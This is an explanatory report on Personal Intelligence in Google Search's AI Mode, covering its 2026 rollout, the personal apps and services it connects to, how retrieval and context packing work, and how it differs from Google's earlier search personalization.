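# Personal Intelligence in Google Search's AI Mode

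## What did Google launch, and who can use it now?

Personal Intelligence lets Google's AI products tailor answers using a person's own data, with permission. The data comes from the person's Google apps: Gmail messages, Google Photos pictures and, by late 2026, calendar entries and payment records. Google introduced the feature in January 2026, first in its chatbot and eight days later in its search engine. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it. By November it was free and available in most of the world, though not in the European Union.

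Google Search long answered queries with a ranked list of links. It now also produces AI-written answers in two forms. The first is AI Overviews, which are summaries that appear above the usual results for many queries.

AI Mode is the part of Search that answers questions in a conversation. Google began testing it in March 2025 with paying subscribers in the US and opened it to everyone in the country that May. Users can type or speak a long question, or add a picture, and ask follow-up questions about the answer. Gemini, Google's family of large language models, generates the answers with the help of web searches. The system divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. When confidence in an AI answer is too low, AI Mode may show web links instead. In its help pages, Google describes AI Mode as an extension of AI Overviews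 with more advanced reasoning. Since May 2026, users have been able to ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode.

The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which is separate from Search but uses the same family of models. People use it on the web and on phones to write, plan and look things up. Both the Gemini app and AI Mode have Personal Intelligence, but each has its own settings for it, and Google has extended the two versions on different dates and to different apps.

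### The January launches

Google first released Personal Intelligence in its chatbot, the Gemini app, on January 14, 2026, as a beta for US subscribers to two of its paid AI plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) gives an example from a tire shop. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for the app, was in line and did not know the tire size of his family's minivan. Gemini found the size, as any chatbot could have, and then suggested one set of tires for daily driving and another for all weather, citing family road trips to Oklahoma that appeared in Google Photos. When Woodward needed the van's license plate number, Gemini took it from a photo, and it identified the exact version of the vehicle from Gmail.

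Woodward uses the story to distinguish retrieving a single detail, such as the plate number, from reasoning across several sources, such as using vacation photos to suggest a type of tire. Retrieval was not entirely new. Some people had already linked Google apps to Gemini for basic lookups, and Google let them keep those links with limited features. Anyone who began setting up Personal Intelligence lost the old links and chose again which apps to connect.

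This first version could draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. It was off by default and worked on the web, Android and iOS, but not with work or school accounts. Woodward said AI Mode would get it "soon".

Eight days later, on January 22, Google brought Personal Intelligence to AI Mode on narrower terms, which it set out in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*. The feature was an experiment in Labs, Google's program for testing unfinished features with volunteers. It was available in English to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US, on personal accounts only, and was off by default. It ran on Gemini 3, and users could connect two apps, Gmail and Google Photos.

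AI Mode started with half of the Gemini app's sources, lacking YouTube and a separate connection to Search. The missing Search connection probably mattered little, because AI Mode is part of Search and Google required anyone using Personal Intelligence there to turn on Web & App Activity, the setting that lets Google save their searches. The lack of YouTube mattered more, since what people watch can reveal interests that never appear in their email.

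In Google's main example for AI Mode, a user asks for things to do and places to eat on an upcoming family trip. AI Mode finds the hotel booking in Gmail and checks Google Photos for what the family did on earlier trips. It then suggests an itinerary that might include an interactive museum for the children and, because the user's photos include many ice cream selfies, an old-fashioned ice cream parlor. In a second example, the user needs a coat. AI Mode uses a flight confirmation in Gmail to identify the destination and month (Chicago in March) and past purchases to identify preferred brands, then recommends windproof coats in a style the user tends to buy.

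The Google employee who wrote the announcement found the sneakers while testing the feature. They were looking for a new pair, and AI Mode suggested an unfamiliar style by a brand they had just bought from, so they bought the sneakers at once. Google also suggested less practical questions, such as what title and genre a film of the user's life would have.

These examples are Google's own, and only one includes an actual outcome, a purchase by an employee. They do show what Google had in mind. In each case, the feature saves the user from typing missing facts into the question, such as the dates, the city, the children's ages, or the favorite brand. It can also bring in a fact the user would not have thought to mention, as with the ice cream.

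### Turning it on

Over a few days, Google showed subscribers an invitation inside AI Mode, and they did not have to apply. Anyone who missed the invitation could open Search, tap their profile, choose "Search personalization" and then "Connected Content Apps", and connect Workspace and Google Photos.

The word "Workspace" can be confusing because Google uses it for two things. It is a group of apps that includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive (file storage), and a person with a personal account connects "Workspace" to connect Gmail. It is also the name of the accounts Google sells to organizations, which cannot use the feature.

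On its help page for the subscriber phase, Google also required users to be 18 or older, signed in to a personal account, and have Web & App Activity and Search personalization turned on. Google also directed users to a Gmail setting, "Smart features in other Google products", which controls whether products outside Workspace can use Gmail data for personalization. Someone who connects Gmail and still gets generic answers may have one of these settings turned off.

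Connecting an app, such as an email account, lets all of what Google calls Search services access it. These include AI Mode, Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles), Maps, Shopping, News, Flights, Hotels and Translate, though the tailored answers Google described were all in AI Mode.

Google described the Workspace connection on its help page as starting with Gmail and later including other apps, such as Calendar and Drive. People who connected Workspace early in 2026 therefore accepted terms under which Google already planned to add their appointments and files. Google presents the later additions as opt-in, but it hasn't said in its announcements whether people who had already connected Workspace must agree again.

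### From US subscribers to most of the world

Google dropped the subscription requirement in the US less than two months after the launch. On March 17, Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026) announced that the feature was available in AI Mode across the country and would gradually reach free users of the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users* confirmed that anyone in the US could turn it on in AI Mode that day, while free users of the chatbot had to wait some weeks. Work and school accounts remained excluded.

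The examples in the March announcement were more demanding than those in January. In one, a user describes a problem with a device but doesn't remember the model, so Google's AI finds it on a purchase receipt and gives instructions for it. In another, a traveler asks where to eat during a layover. A good answer has to account for the person's tastes, the arrival and departure gates, the walk between them and the time left before the next flight boards. An error in any one of these could make the recommendation useless, whereas a suggestion for sneakers could still be useful with one detail wrong.

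Personal Intelligence became available abroad first in the Gemini app. In April, Google offered the app's version to AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK, according to *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide*. Google planned to extend it to free users within weeks.

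Google made Personal Intelligence in AI Mode much more widely available on May 19, at I/O, its annual developer conference. *A new era for AI Search* announced that Google was extending it to nearly 200 countries and territories and 98 languages, with no subscription required. Four months earlier, it had been an English-language experiment for American subscribers. Google also made a newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, the default in AI Mode everywhere on the same day.

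As of October 26, Google did not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to MacSouverain's *Ton Gmail au service de la pub Google, l'Europe attend son tour* (2026), an article on a small French site about privacy and Apple computers. The site checked Google's list of countries where people can connect apps to Search and found no EU member on it. It also noted that Google had given neither a reason nor a date for a change. Google's announcement did not mention Europe, so readers could easily assume that "nearly 200" included it.

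The evidence that the EU is excluded is fairly firm because it comes from Google's own list. The evidence for the UK and Switzerland is a little weaker. MacSouverain names both as excluded, but what it reports of the list concerns EU states. Google's page on the Gemini version supports their exclusion, since it rules out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. However, that page covers the chatbot, and availability has not always changed at the same time for the two products.

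The exclusions are consistent with the May figure if Google counts some territories separately. The United Nations has 193 members, and excluding the 30 states of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK leaves 161. If those exclusions already applied in May, Google's count must include several dozen territories. Google does count some places that way. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), an article based partly on Google's help page, lists Taiwan, Hong Kong, Macau, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the places supported on November 1. Users still had to be at least 18 and have a personal account. In some regions, they could connect Gmail but not Google Photos.

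By then, information from connected apps could help personalize ads, which it could not in January. Google had changed its privacy policy in October to allow this, Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception*.

### Apps that AI Mode can act in

Until July, users could connect only stores of personal material for AI Mode to read. On July 16, Google added connections to services in which AI Mode can carry out tasks. *Connect more of your apps to Search* (Mistry and Araújo, 2026) describes three. A user planning a barbecue can work out a grocery list in AI Mode and, with a linked account at the delivery company Instacart, send the ingredients to an Instacart cart, then pay in Instacart's app or on its website. AI Mode can also show flyer templates from Canva, a design service, and save a playlist the user has put together in conversation to YouTube Music. These were the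 only services at launch (MacRumors, *Google Search Now Connects to Instacart, Canva and YouTube Music*, 2026), and Google offered them only in the US.

Google uses the term "connected apps" for two kinds of app. Gmail is a connected content app, which AI Mode reads to learn about the user. Instacart is a connected service, where AI Mode adds items on the user's behalf. The two can work together, since a grocery list could reflect tastes that AI Mode has inferred from old receipts in Gmail. Misreading an email makes an answer worse, while a mistake in a connected service can leave the wrong items in a shopping cart.

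The list of services grew quickly in the fall. On October 28, *Build and manage Connected Apps in one place* (Mistry and Lowe, 2026) announced new partners and a platform for outside developers to build apps for both Gemini and Search. Developers could sign up for a preview. Google could arrange partnerships with three services individually, but a common platform makes a much longer list feasible.

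In November, Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, announced several new connected apps on social media. *Google Wants You To Connect More Apps To Search* (Schwartz, 2026) collects his posts. On November 13, Stein named Adobe, the meditation app Calm and the exercise company Peloton. A week later, he added the supermarket chains Albertsons, Safeway and Shaw's, the retailer Target, the credit bureau Experian and the tax preparer H&R Block, all starting in the US. Google's *Get your year-end tasks done with new Connected Apps* (2026) advertised the group as a way to handle groceries, credit scores and home services inside Search.

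Google had added home services to AI Mode on November 4 in a simpler form. AI Mode helps users compare plumbers or electricians and offers direct links for booking through companies such as Angi and Thumbtack. The links lead to the company's site, and Stein's post did not mention having to connect an account first.

### Calendar, Wallet, Drive and the chatbot

The number of apps that AI Mode can read grew more slowly. In May, Google promised to add Google Calendar "soon". On November 23, *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (Stein, 2026) announced the next additions, which "join Gmail, Calendar, and Photos", according to a passage Schwartz quotes. Calendar therefore arrived in the six months between the two announcements, but neither gives the exact date.

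The first of the new apps was Google Wallet, which holds payment cards and passes and began connecting to AI Mode in a rollout that started on November 23. According to Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026), Google suggests using the connection to plan for financial goals, find everyday spending to cut and choose the credit card that earns the most on a purchase. AI Mode can only read this information and cannot move, manage or invest money.

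The amount of data available depends on what the user keeps in Wallet. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, a help page for the Gemini version, lists payment methods, data that other Google services have saved in Wallet, and details of financial accounts linked through companies such as Plaid, which connects bank accounts to apps. If the same holds in AI Mode, a user with linked bank accounts would share far more than one who keeps a single card in Wallet.

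Google planned to connect Google Drive within weeks, which will let AI Mode use information from a person's documents, spreadsheets and PDFs. Google's example is a plan for preparing for tax season. The Gemini app was due in the same period, so that a user can explore an idea in the chatbot and continue with it in Search. Schenck (2026), in *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence*, wrote that AI Mode could already see a person's Gemini history. But Stein, as quoted by Schwartz, said that people could already connect their Search history to the Gemini app and that the reverse would "soon" be possible. Stein's version is safer to rely on because it comes from Google and matches the list of sources in the January launch.

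The Gemini app has generally received new data sources before AI Mode. According to Schenck, it got Wallet a little over a week earlier. It still reads several kinds of data that Google has not announced for AI Mode.

| Personal data | AI Mode, January 22 | AI Mode, November 23 | Gemini app, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google Photos | Yes | Yes | Yes, for eligible users |
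| Calendar | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wallet | No | Rolling out | Yes |
| Drive | No | Within weeks | Yes |
| Chats in the Gemini app | No | Within weeks | Part of the app itself |
| YouTube | No | Not announced | Yes |
| Contacts | No | Not announced | Yes |

The steps for connecting apps had hardly changed by November. A user opens Search Personalization, selects "Connected Apps" (formerly "Connected Content Apps") and picks apps from the list. Google also promised to add an icon below each tailored answer to show which personal context AI Mode used.

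In the November announcement, Google said that answers in both AI Mode and AI Overviews would begin to reflect a person's recent activity in Search, so that someone planning a trip could pick up in a new thread where they had left off. Nothing in the announcement suggests that AI Overviews had begun to draw on Gmail or Photos.

### How many people use it

Google reported in May 2026 that AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users, a year after its debut, and that queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Over four quarters, that growth would bring queries to more than 16 times their starting number, which Google did not state.

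Google has not published how many AI Mode users connect their apps. In March it wrote that people appreciated the tailored help and were asking new types of questions, but it gave no numbers. The billion users it reported include everyone who used AI Mode in a month, while Personal Intelligence stays off until an adult with a personal account in a supported country chooses to connect an app. The feature had also only just become available outside the United States when Google reported that figure. Based on Google's published statements, the number of people with a mailbox connected to Search could be in the hundreds of millions or a small fraction of that.

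## How does AI Mode combine a question, a mailbox and the web into one answer?

To tailor an answer, AI Mode has to find a few useful facts among thousands of emails and photos, then combine them with information from the web. In January 2026, Google published its fullest account of the process, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), which describes an "engine" that connects Gemini models to a person's apps. When a question calls for personal data, the model sends a request to the engine, which retrieves the data from Gmail, Photos or another app the user has connected.

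The paper is mostly about the Gemini app, which already had Personal Intelligence. However, a diagram in the paper shows Search on the same engine, marked "coming soon", and AI Mode got the feature that same month, so the two products probably share most of the underlying system. Google's pages about Search give less detail than the paper about personal data and more about the web.

| Step | Does Google describe it for the Gemini app? | Does Google describe it for AI Mode? |
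|---|---|---|
| Decide whether personal data would help | Yes | No |
| Search the connected apps | Yes, through tool calls | Yes, but without the method |
| Rank items by meaning | Briefly | No |
| Select and condense the best items | Yes, as context packing | Partly: it mentions summaries and excerpts |
| Search the web | Not in the paper | Yes, as query fan-out |
| Write the answer | Yes | Yes |

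The order in the table is a simplification, since a model can read what it has found and then search again.

Venkatachary describes retrieving data from Google's own products, and says encryption protects it in storage and as it moves "between our systems". Nothing in the paper indicates that the processing happens on the user's phone.

### Deciding whether personal data would help

Some questions, such as what to pack for a trip, depend on personal facts, while others, such as the height of Mount Everest, have the same answer for everyone. According to Venkatachary, the system separates general queries from complex personal requests and answers the general ones faster. On its page about the Gemini version, Google says the app determines whether a user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with the answer. Google does not explain in either place whether the main model makes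 this decision or a smaller, faster one makes it first.

Google had already announced in November 2025 that Search would send the hardest questions from US subscribers to its strongest model and keep using faster models for simple ones. A simple question can still be personal. A good answer to "What coat should I buy?" could depend on where the person is going, what they own and what they like to wear.

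That question contains no reference to a trip or a mailbox, so it is harder to classify than "when is my flight?" If the system skips the personal search, the user gets a generic list of coats and has to type in the missing facts. If it runs that search unnecessarily, the answer takes longer and may include irrelevant facts about the user, a problem Google calls over-personalization.

### Searching the connected apps

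A language model generates text and cannot open a mailbox on its own. Developers therefore give it tools, which are functions it can call by writing a request in a fixed format. For example, it might request a Gmail search for flight confirmations from the past three months. Other software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model can then write its answer or make another tool call.

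In earlier versions of the Gemini app, users directed these searches themselves, such as by typing "@Gmail" to look up flight details. With Personal Intelligence, the model selects what to search for. Venkatachary gives the example of someone who asks for restaurants near their hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip and also for things the user did not mention, such as past restaurant reservations that show what they like. The flight's arrival time also matters because it determines which meals the person will be in town for.

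Google uses nearly the same example on its help page for Search. It says its models might check a person's emails and photos for the hotel reservation, the flight itinerary and the restaurants they visited on earlier trips, then summarize what they find. This is the clearest evidence that AI Mode gathers personal data in much the same way as the Gemini app.

Each of these searches has to pick a few items from a very large number. Matching words is often not enough, since a receipt for a "parka" may not contain the word "coat". Venkatachary writes that the retrieval builds on Google's research into dense retrieval, including Gemini Embeddings, its models for turning text into numbers.

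In dense retrieval, an embedding model converts each item into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Items with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the search into a vector in the same way and ranks the items by how closely their directions match. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

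Here q is the vector for the search and d is the vector for an item, such as an email. The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the vectors, so a long email gets no advantage from its length alone. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most of them have no meaning that a person could name. For illustration, suppose that there are only three, standing for travel, clothing and advertising. A flight confirmation has the vector (9, 1, 1), a coat receipt (1, 8, 1) and an airline's sale newsletter (6, 0, 8). The model searches for an upcoming trip, with the vector (9, 1, 0). For the flight confirmation, the calculation is:

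(9 × 9 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1) / (√82 × √83) = 82 / 82.5 ≈ 0.99

The table compares that search with a search for past clothing purchases, (1, 9, 0), and with a single search for the whole question about a coat for a trip, (1, 1, 0).

| Item | "Upcoming trip" | "Clothing purchases" | Whole question at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight confirmation | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Coat receipt | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
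| Airline sale newsletter | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.42 |

Searching with the whole question matches the flight confirmation and the receipt only moderately, because each email covers half of the question. The two narrower searches each find the right email with a score near 1. In a mailbox with thousands of emails, a narrower search could put the flight confirmation near the top of the list, while the whole question could rank it below other messages about travel or clothes. Tool calls help because the model can divide the question before it searches.

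A search based on similarity of meaning would score last year's flight to Denver about as high as next month's flight to Chicago, so the system also has to filter by date or leave the model to compare the dates. Dense retrieval is also weak at finding exact strings, such as a booking code, so many search systems combine it with word matching. Google has not said which similarity measure Personal Intelligence uses or whether it combines the two methods.

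### Fitting the results into the context window

Google could in theory skip all this searching and give the model everything. The obstacle is the context window. Models measure text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and Gemini 3 could take in 1 million tokens at once. Suppose that a person has 40,000 emails averaging 500 tokens each:

40,000 × 500 = 20,000,000 tokens

That is 20 times the size of the window, so only 2,000 of the emails, or 5%, would fit. These numbers are illustrative, and many people have more emails. Venkatachary writes that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the window "by orders of magnitude", which would mean at least 100 million tokens. At 500 tokens each, that would be 200,000 emails, although a large photo library could account for much of the total.

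Newer models have not removed the problem. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026) gives the context window of Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Mode's current default, as 1,048,576 tokens. The model's input, reasoning and output share that space, and in AI Mode the input also includes the conversation so far and material from the web.

Even a mailbox that fit in the context window would be expensive to read for every question. Google charges outside developers $1.50 per million input tokens for Hydrogen, according to Digital Matters. At that price, filling the window would cost about $1.57 per question, while 5,000 well-chosen tokens would cost less than a cent. Google's own costs are presumably lower, but reading 200 times as much text would still take far more computing.

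Google's solution is context packing, which Venkatachary describes as a way to "identify and synthesize" the right pieces of information for the model's working memory. SiliconANGLE (2026) explains it more simply as finding and using only the specific data that a prompt requires. Google has not published the algorithm. One simple way to picture it is as choosing the most relevant items that fit within a token budget:

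maximize Σ rᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢxᵢ ≤ B

Each item i has a relevance score rᵢ and a length of tᵢ tokens. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the system includes the item and 0 otherwise, and B is the budget. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag with the most valuable things it can hold.

Suppose the budget is 1,200 tokens and the system has found four emails for the coat question.

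| Email | Relevance score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flight confirmation | 10 | 600 |
| Coat receipt | 9 | 500 |
| Hotel booking | 7 | 700 |
| Boots receipt | 6 | 400 |

No three of these emails fit. The best pair is the flight confirmation and the coat receipt, with a total score of 19 and a total length of 1,100 tokens. But most of a flight confirmation is baggage rules and legal text, and the useful part might be "Chicago, March 12 to 15". If the system condenses each email to a line of 30 tokens, all four take up 120 tokens.

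Google's help page for Search suggests that AI Mode condenses items this way. Google says that it may use summaries, excerpts and inferences from emails, files and media to answer a prompt, and that the "summary" of a short or especially relevant email may be the entire email.

Real packing must be more complicated than this example, because an item's relevance depends on what the system has already chosen. Once the model has the flight confirmation, a hotel booking for the same city and dates adds little to an answer about coats. Condensing also loses details. If the summary leaves out the departure date and the user then asks whether the coat will arrive in time, the system has to go back to the email.

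This method suits questions that depend on a few facts. It is less suited to questions that depend on all of a person's records, such as how much they spent on clothes last year, because any receipt the search misses makes the total too low. Venkatachary acknowledges a similar problem with requests to summarize last month's activities, because the system might have information on only a fraction of them.

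### Searching the web

The mailbox can supply the destination and the user's taste, but it can't show which coats are on sale today. For that, AI Mode uses query fan-out, which breaks a question into smaller searches. Sood (2026), in *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers*, gives the example of someone who wants a light laptop with a long battery life that can handle video editing. The user can put all three requirements in one question instead of running a search for each.

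Google has expanded fan-out as its models have improved. Google said Gemini 3 let Search run more searches per question and find relevant pages that it might previously have missed. Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) reports that Google made a similar claim about the newer model and said it is better at following instructions and calling tools. Better tool calling should also help with connected apps, although Google was describing Search in general. According to PPC Land, a web page can appear in AI Mode only if Google has indexed it and it is eligible to appear in Search with a snippet.

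Google has not explained how personal facts enter this stage. AI Mode could add them to its searches, for example by looking for windproof coats from a brand the person prefers. Or it could run general searches and use the person's tastes only to choose among the results. Searching by brand finds more of that brand's products but may miss a better coat from another company, while general searches give the model more alternatives.

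### The coat example from start to finish

Google's launch example, in which a user needs a coat for an upcoming trip, involves every step. Google does not list the individual searches, but the process would have to go roughly as follows.

The question mentions a trip without naming a place, so the system has a reason to check the connected apps. The model searches Gmail for upcoming travel and finds the flight to Chicago in March. A separate search finds receipts for clothes. If the receipts show several purchases from the same two brands, the model can infer that the user likes those brands, though some of the purchases could have been gifts. The engine passes the flight details and a short summary of the purchases to the model.

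Next, the model needs the weather, which isn't in the flight confirmation. Reliable forecasts cover only the coming days, so for a trip several weeks away the model has to rely on Chicago's typical March weather, which it may have learned in training or may find on the web. Cold and wind make a windproof coat a sensible choice. Google also calls the suggested coats "versatile", which suits March because temperatures can vary widely from day to day.

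AI Mode can now search for products using a much more specific request than the one the user typed: a windproof coat for a cold city, in a style close to what the user already buys, preferably from certain brands. The web searches return coats with their prices and reviews, and the model uses these and the personal facts to write a recommendation.

A mistake about the destination matters more than a mistake about the user's favorite brand. If the model uses the wrong flight and plans for Miami, every coat on the list will be wrong, but coats from the wrong brand will still be warm enough. The user can also spot a wrong city more easily than a wrong assumption about taste, as long as the answer mentions the city.

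### Models and response time

Google has changed the default model in AI Mode at least four times. AI Mode began with a custom version of Gemini 2.0 and moved to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, according to PPC Land. Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default worldwide in December 2025, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Gemini 4 Hydrogen became the default for all users on November 12, 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Google also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews.

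Subscribers to AI Pro and AI Ultra can choose a stronger model. Google gave them Gemini 4 Carbon in early November. On December 3, it added Gemini 4 Neon as an option next to Hydrogen (Schwartz, 2026, *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*).

It is less clear which model has handled tailored answers at each stage. Woodward wrote that Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app worked from the start with every model a user could select. For AI Mode, Google specified Gemini 3 Pro on its help page for the subscriber phase, although Gemini 3 Flash was the default at the time. Early testers may therefore have had a stronger model than the people who later got the feature for free. Hydrogen presumably now writes tailored answers for anyone who hasn't chosen another model.

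People expect Search to be fast, so a stronger model is not always the better choice. Venkatachary describes a constant balance between response time and quality. Personal questions need more processing, and some steps have to wait for others. If four web searches take 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 seconds, running them at the same time takes 0.8 seconds, while running them in turn takes 2.6. But AI Mode cannot look up the weather at the destination until it has found the flight, so the time spent searching Gmail adds to the total. Each further round of personal searches also adds to the wait.

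Google has given no response times for personalized answers. Digital Matters reports that Google says Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times faster than Gemini 3.8 Flash at its default setting. That speeds up the model's part of the work, including deciding what to search for, but not the retrieval of emails or web pages.

Users of the Gemini app's "Thinking" and "Pro" models can choose "Answer now" to get a faster response. Venkatachary describes this option only for the Gemini app.

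### What the user sees

9to5Google's *AI Mode rolling out Personal Intelligence to make Google Search ‘uniquely yours’* describes how AI Mode showed users that it was using Personal Intelligence when the feature launched. While preparing an answer, AI Mode displayed "Checking Connected Apps" and "Applying Personal Intelligence". In the answer, Gmail and Google Photos icons appeared in the citations next to the statements they supported. At the end, users could select "Try without personalization" to get a new version.

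In the Gemini app, the progress message may read "Personalizing" or "Personal Intelligence", Venkatachary writes. Google says that the app will "try to" refer to the connected sources it used or explain how it used them, and that if it doesn't, users can ask.

The source icons are the most informative of these. In the coat example, a Gmail icon beside "Chicago in March" would show the user that the city came from an email rather than a guess. An inference such as a favorite brand is harder to cite, since it may come from a dozen receipts. The option to retry lets the user compare the two answers to see what the personal data changed, but the comparison is inexact because a language model can word an answer differently or pick other products each time it runs.

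The progress messages are weaker evidence, because AI Mode can check for personal data without using it. They also don't always refer to connected apps. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google’s AI Mode Checking For Personalized Information* describes a user who had not connected Gmail or Google Photos but still saw "Checking for personalized info" after searching for "best quarterback ever". The user had earlier run a series of searches about one brand, then searched for that type of product and got an answer marked as personalized, with the brand at the top. The user could not document the earlier case for privacy reasons, but attributed the result to their Search activity. Google was using such activity to personalize results long before it could read users' email.

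## How does this differ from the way Google Search personalized results before?

Google has personalized Search for more than twenty years, and it first showed people their own emails beside web results in 2012. Until recently, it used personal data either to reorder links that anyone could get or to display a private item, such as a flight confirmation, next to them. AI Mode can use the same kinds of data to decide what to search for and to write the answer.

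### Search history, 2005 to 2011

On June 28, 2005, Google's Labs team released Personalized Search, an experiment that ordered a person's results based on their earlier searches. In Google's (2005) example, someone who often searched for music and then looked up "bass" might get pages about the instrument rather than the fish. People had to sign up with a Google account. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) dates the first version to 2004 and its merger with the main search engine to 2005.

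In *Personally speaking*, Kamvar and Mayer (2007) told signed-in users that they might not notice any difference in their results until Google had learned their preferences. When Sep Kamvar, who led the engineering and was a Miami Dolphins fan, searched for "dolphins", he got pages about the football team, while a colleague who was a marine biologist got more about the animals.

On December 4, 2009, the date of Search Engine Watch's *Google Enables Personalizes Search for Signed-Out Users* (2009), Google extended personalization to people who were not signed in. The change applied worldwide and in more than forty languages, according to a Google statement in Softpedia's *The search engine has rolled out Personalized Search for everyone* (2009). People who didn't want it had to opt out. Google kept up to 180 days of searches and clicks, linked to the browser by an anonymous cookie (eWeek's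 *Google Opens Personalized Results to All*).

Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results* gives the example of someone who favored Amazon. The boost might move an Amazon page from just below the first page of results onto it, but it would not help Amazon when the same person searched for a plumber, because Amazon was nowhere near relevant to that search.

Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (November 2011) distinguished context, which includes a search's language, its location and the search just before it, from personalization, which reflects the searcher's own interests and contacts. The company still uses this distinction. Amit Singhal, a senior Google engineer, wrote that Google was not confident enough to say that a person was interested in the *New York Times* and not the *Wall Street Journal*. He added that Google would still want to offer a variety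 of sources even if it could identify the one a person would like most.

### Private items in the results, 2012 and 2013

On January 10, 2012, Google began mixing private material into the results themselves. Google's *Search, plus Your World* (2012) introduced results from Google+, then the company's social network, including posts and photos that friends had shared only with the user. Singhal's family had a dog named Chikoo after a fruit, and his search for "chikoo" returned both results about the fruit and the family's private photos of the dog. Each personal result was labeled "Public", "Limited" or "Only you", and users could remove all personal results with a switch at the top of the page.

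Google added email on August 8, in a limited trial that people could sign up for. In Google's *Building the search engine of the future*, a user planning a bike trip to Tahoe sees emails from friends about trails and restaurants to the right of the web results. *Google to include people's Gmail in search results* (Liedtke, 2012) adds that Google would sometimes put an answer taken directly from an email at the top of the page. By October, many testers had asked to search their Drive files as well, according to Google's *Find your stuff faster in Gmail and Search* (2012). AI Mode did not yet connect to Drive in late November 2026.

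On August 14, 2013, Google announced that all English-speaking users in the US would be able to get direct answers about their own affairs. *Just ask Google for your flights, reservations, package delivery info and more* (Livne, 2013) lists queries such as "Is my flight on time?", "my purchases" and "Show me my photos from Thailand". The answers came from Gmail, Google Calendar and Google+. Google had already offered this sort of information for more than a year in Google Now, its phone assistant.

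By 2013, Search could access much of the data that Personal Intelligence now uses, but users had to know what to ask for and combine the results themselves. Someone who needed a coat for a trip to Chicago could look up their flight, check the weather and search for coats, but Search would not use the flight details to decide which coats to show.

### The promise of May 2025

On May 20, 2025, Google announced that AI Mode would combine these pieces. Reid (2025) wrote in *AI in Search* that AI Mode would "soon" make suggestions based on past searches and let people connect other Google apps, starting with Gmail. In Reid's example, a group of friends who like food and music want things to do in Nashville. AI Mode suggests restaurants with outdoor seating, based on the user's earlier bookings and searches, and events near the hotel named in a confirmation email. Google's chief executive, Pichai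 (2025), called the idea "personal context" in *Google I/O 2025*.

A small part of Personal Intelligence arrived on August 21, when AI Mode began tailoring restaurant suggestions for US users who had joined the experiment in Labs (Stein, 2025, *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally*). The suggestions drew on users' earlier conversations and on places they had searched for or tapped in Search and Maps, but not on email.

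Google launched the Gmail connection eight months after announcing it and has not fully explained the delay. About a month before the launch, Nick Fox, the executive in charge of Search, said that some employees were testing the feature but gave no release date. Search Engine Journal's *Google's AI Mode Personal Context Features "Still To Come"* interpreted the delay as a matter of product design and permissions rather than the model's capabilities, but the remarks it quotes give no reason. Venkatachary later gave a technical explanation, saying that with a new engine and Gemini 3, Google "now" had the capabilities it needed.

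Both explanations could be right for different months. Google put Gemini 3 Pro into Search on the day it released the model, and Fox discussed that release in the same interview. So the lack of a good enough model can't explain the last weeks of the wait, but it could explain the earlier months. Fox said that people were meanwhile typing the missing context into their questions, which made the questions two to three times as long.

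### The same question under each system

Suppose a user who has booked a flight to Chicago in March searches for "coat for my trip". Google has described the result in the AI Mode row. The results in the other rows are inferred from its descriptions of the older systems.

| System | Personal data | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Search, 2005 and 2009 | Past searches and clicks | Links about travel coats, with the user's favorite shops slightly higher |
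| Search plus Your World, January 2012 | Google+ posts and photos | The same links, mixed with friends' posts about coats or trips |
| Gmail trial, August 2012 | Emails related to the search | The same links, with emails about coats or trips on the right |
| Private answers, 2013 | Gmail, Calendar, Google+ | The same links; flight details if the user asks for "my flights" |
| AI Mode, 2026 | Gmail and Photos | A written recommendation of windproof coats for Chicago in March, with preferred brands in mind |

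In the first four systems, the web results answer the question as the user typed it. Personal data can move a link up or down, or add a private item, but the search engine doesn't use it to work out that "my trip" means Chicago. AI Mode uses the flight confirmation to turn a vague question into a specific one, and then writes an answer shaped by private facts.

Private and public information also become harder to tell apart. In 2012, Google Search showed an email about Tahoe in its own box, whereas a single sentence in an AI Mode answer may draw on several emails and web pages.

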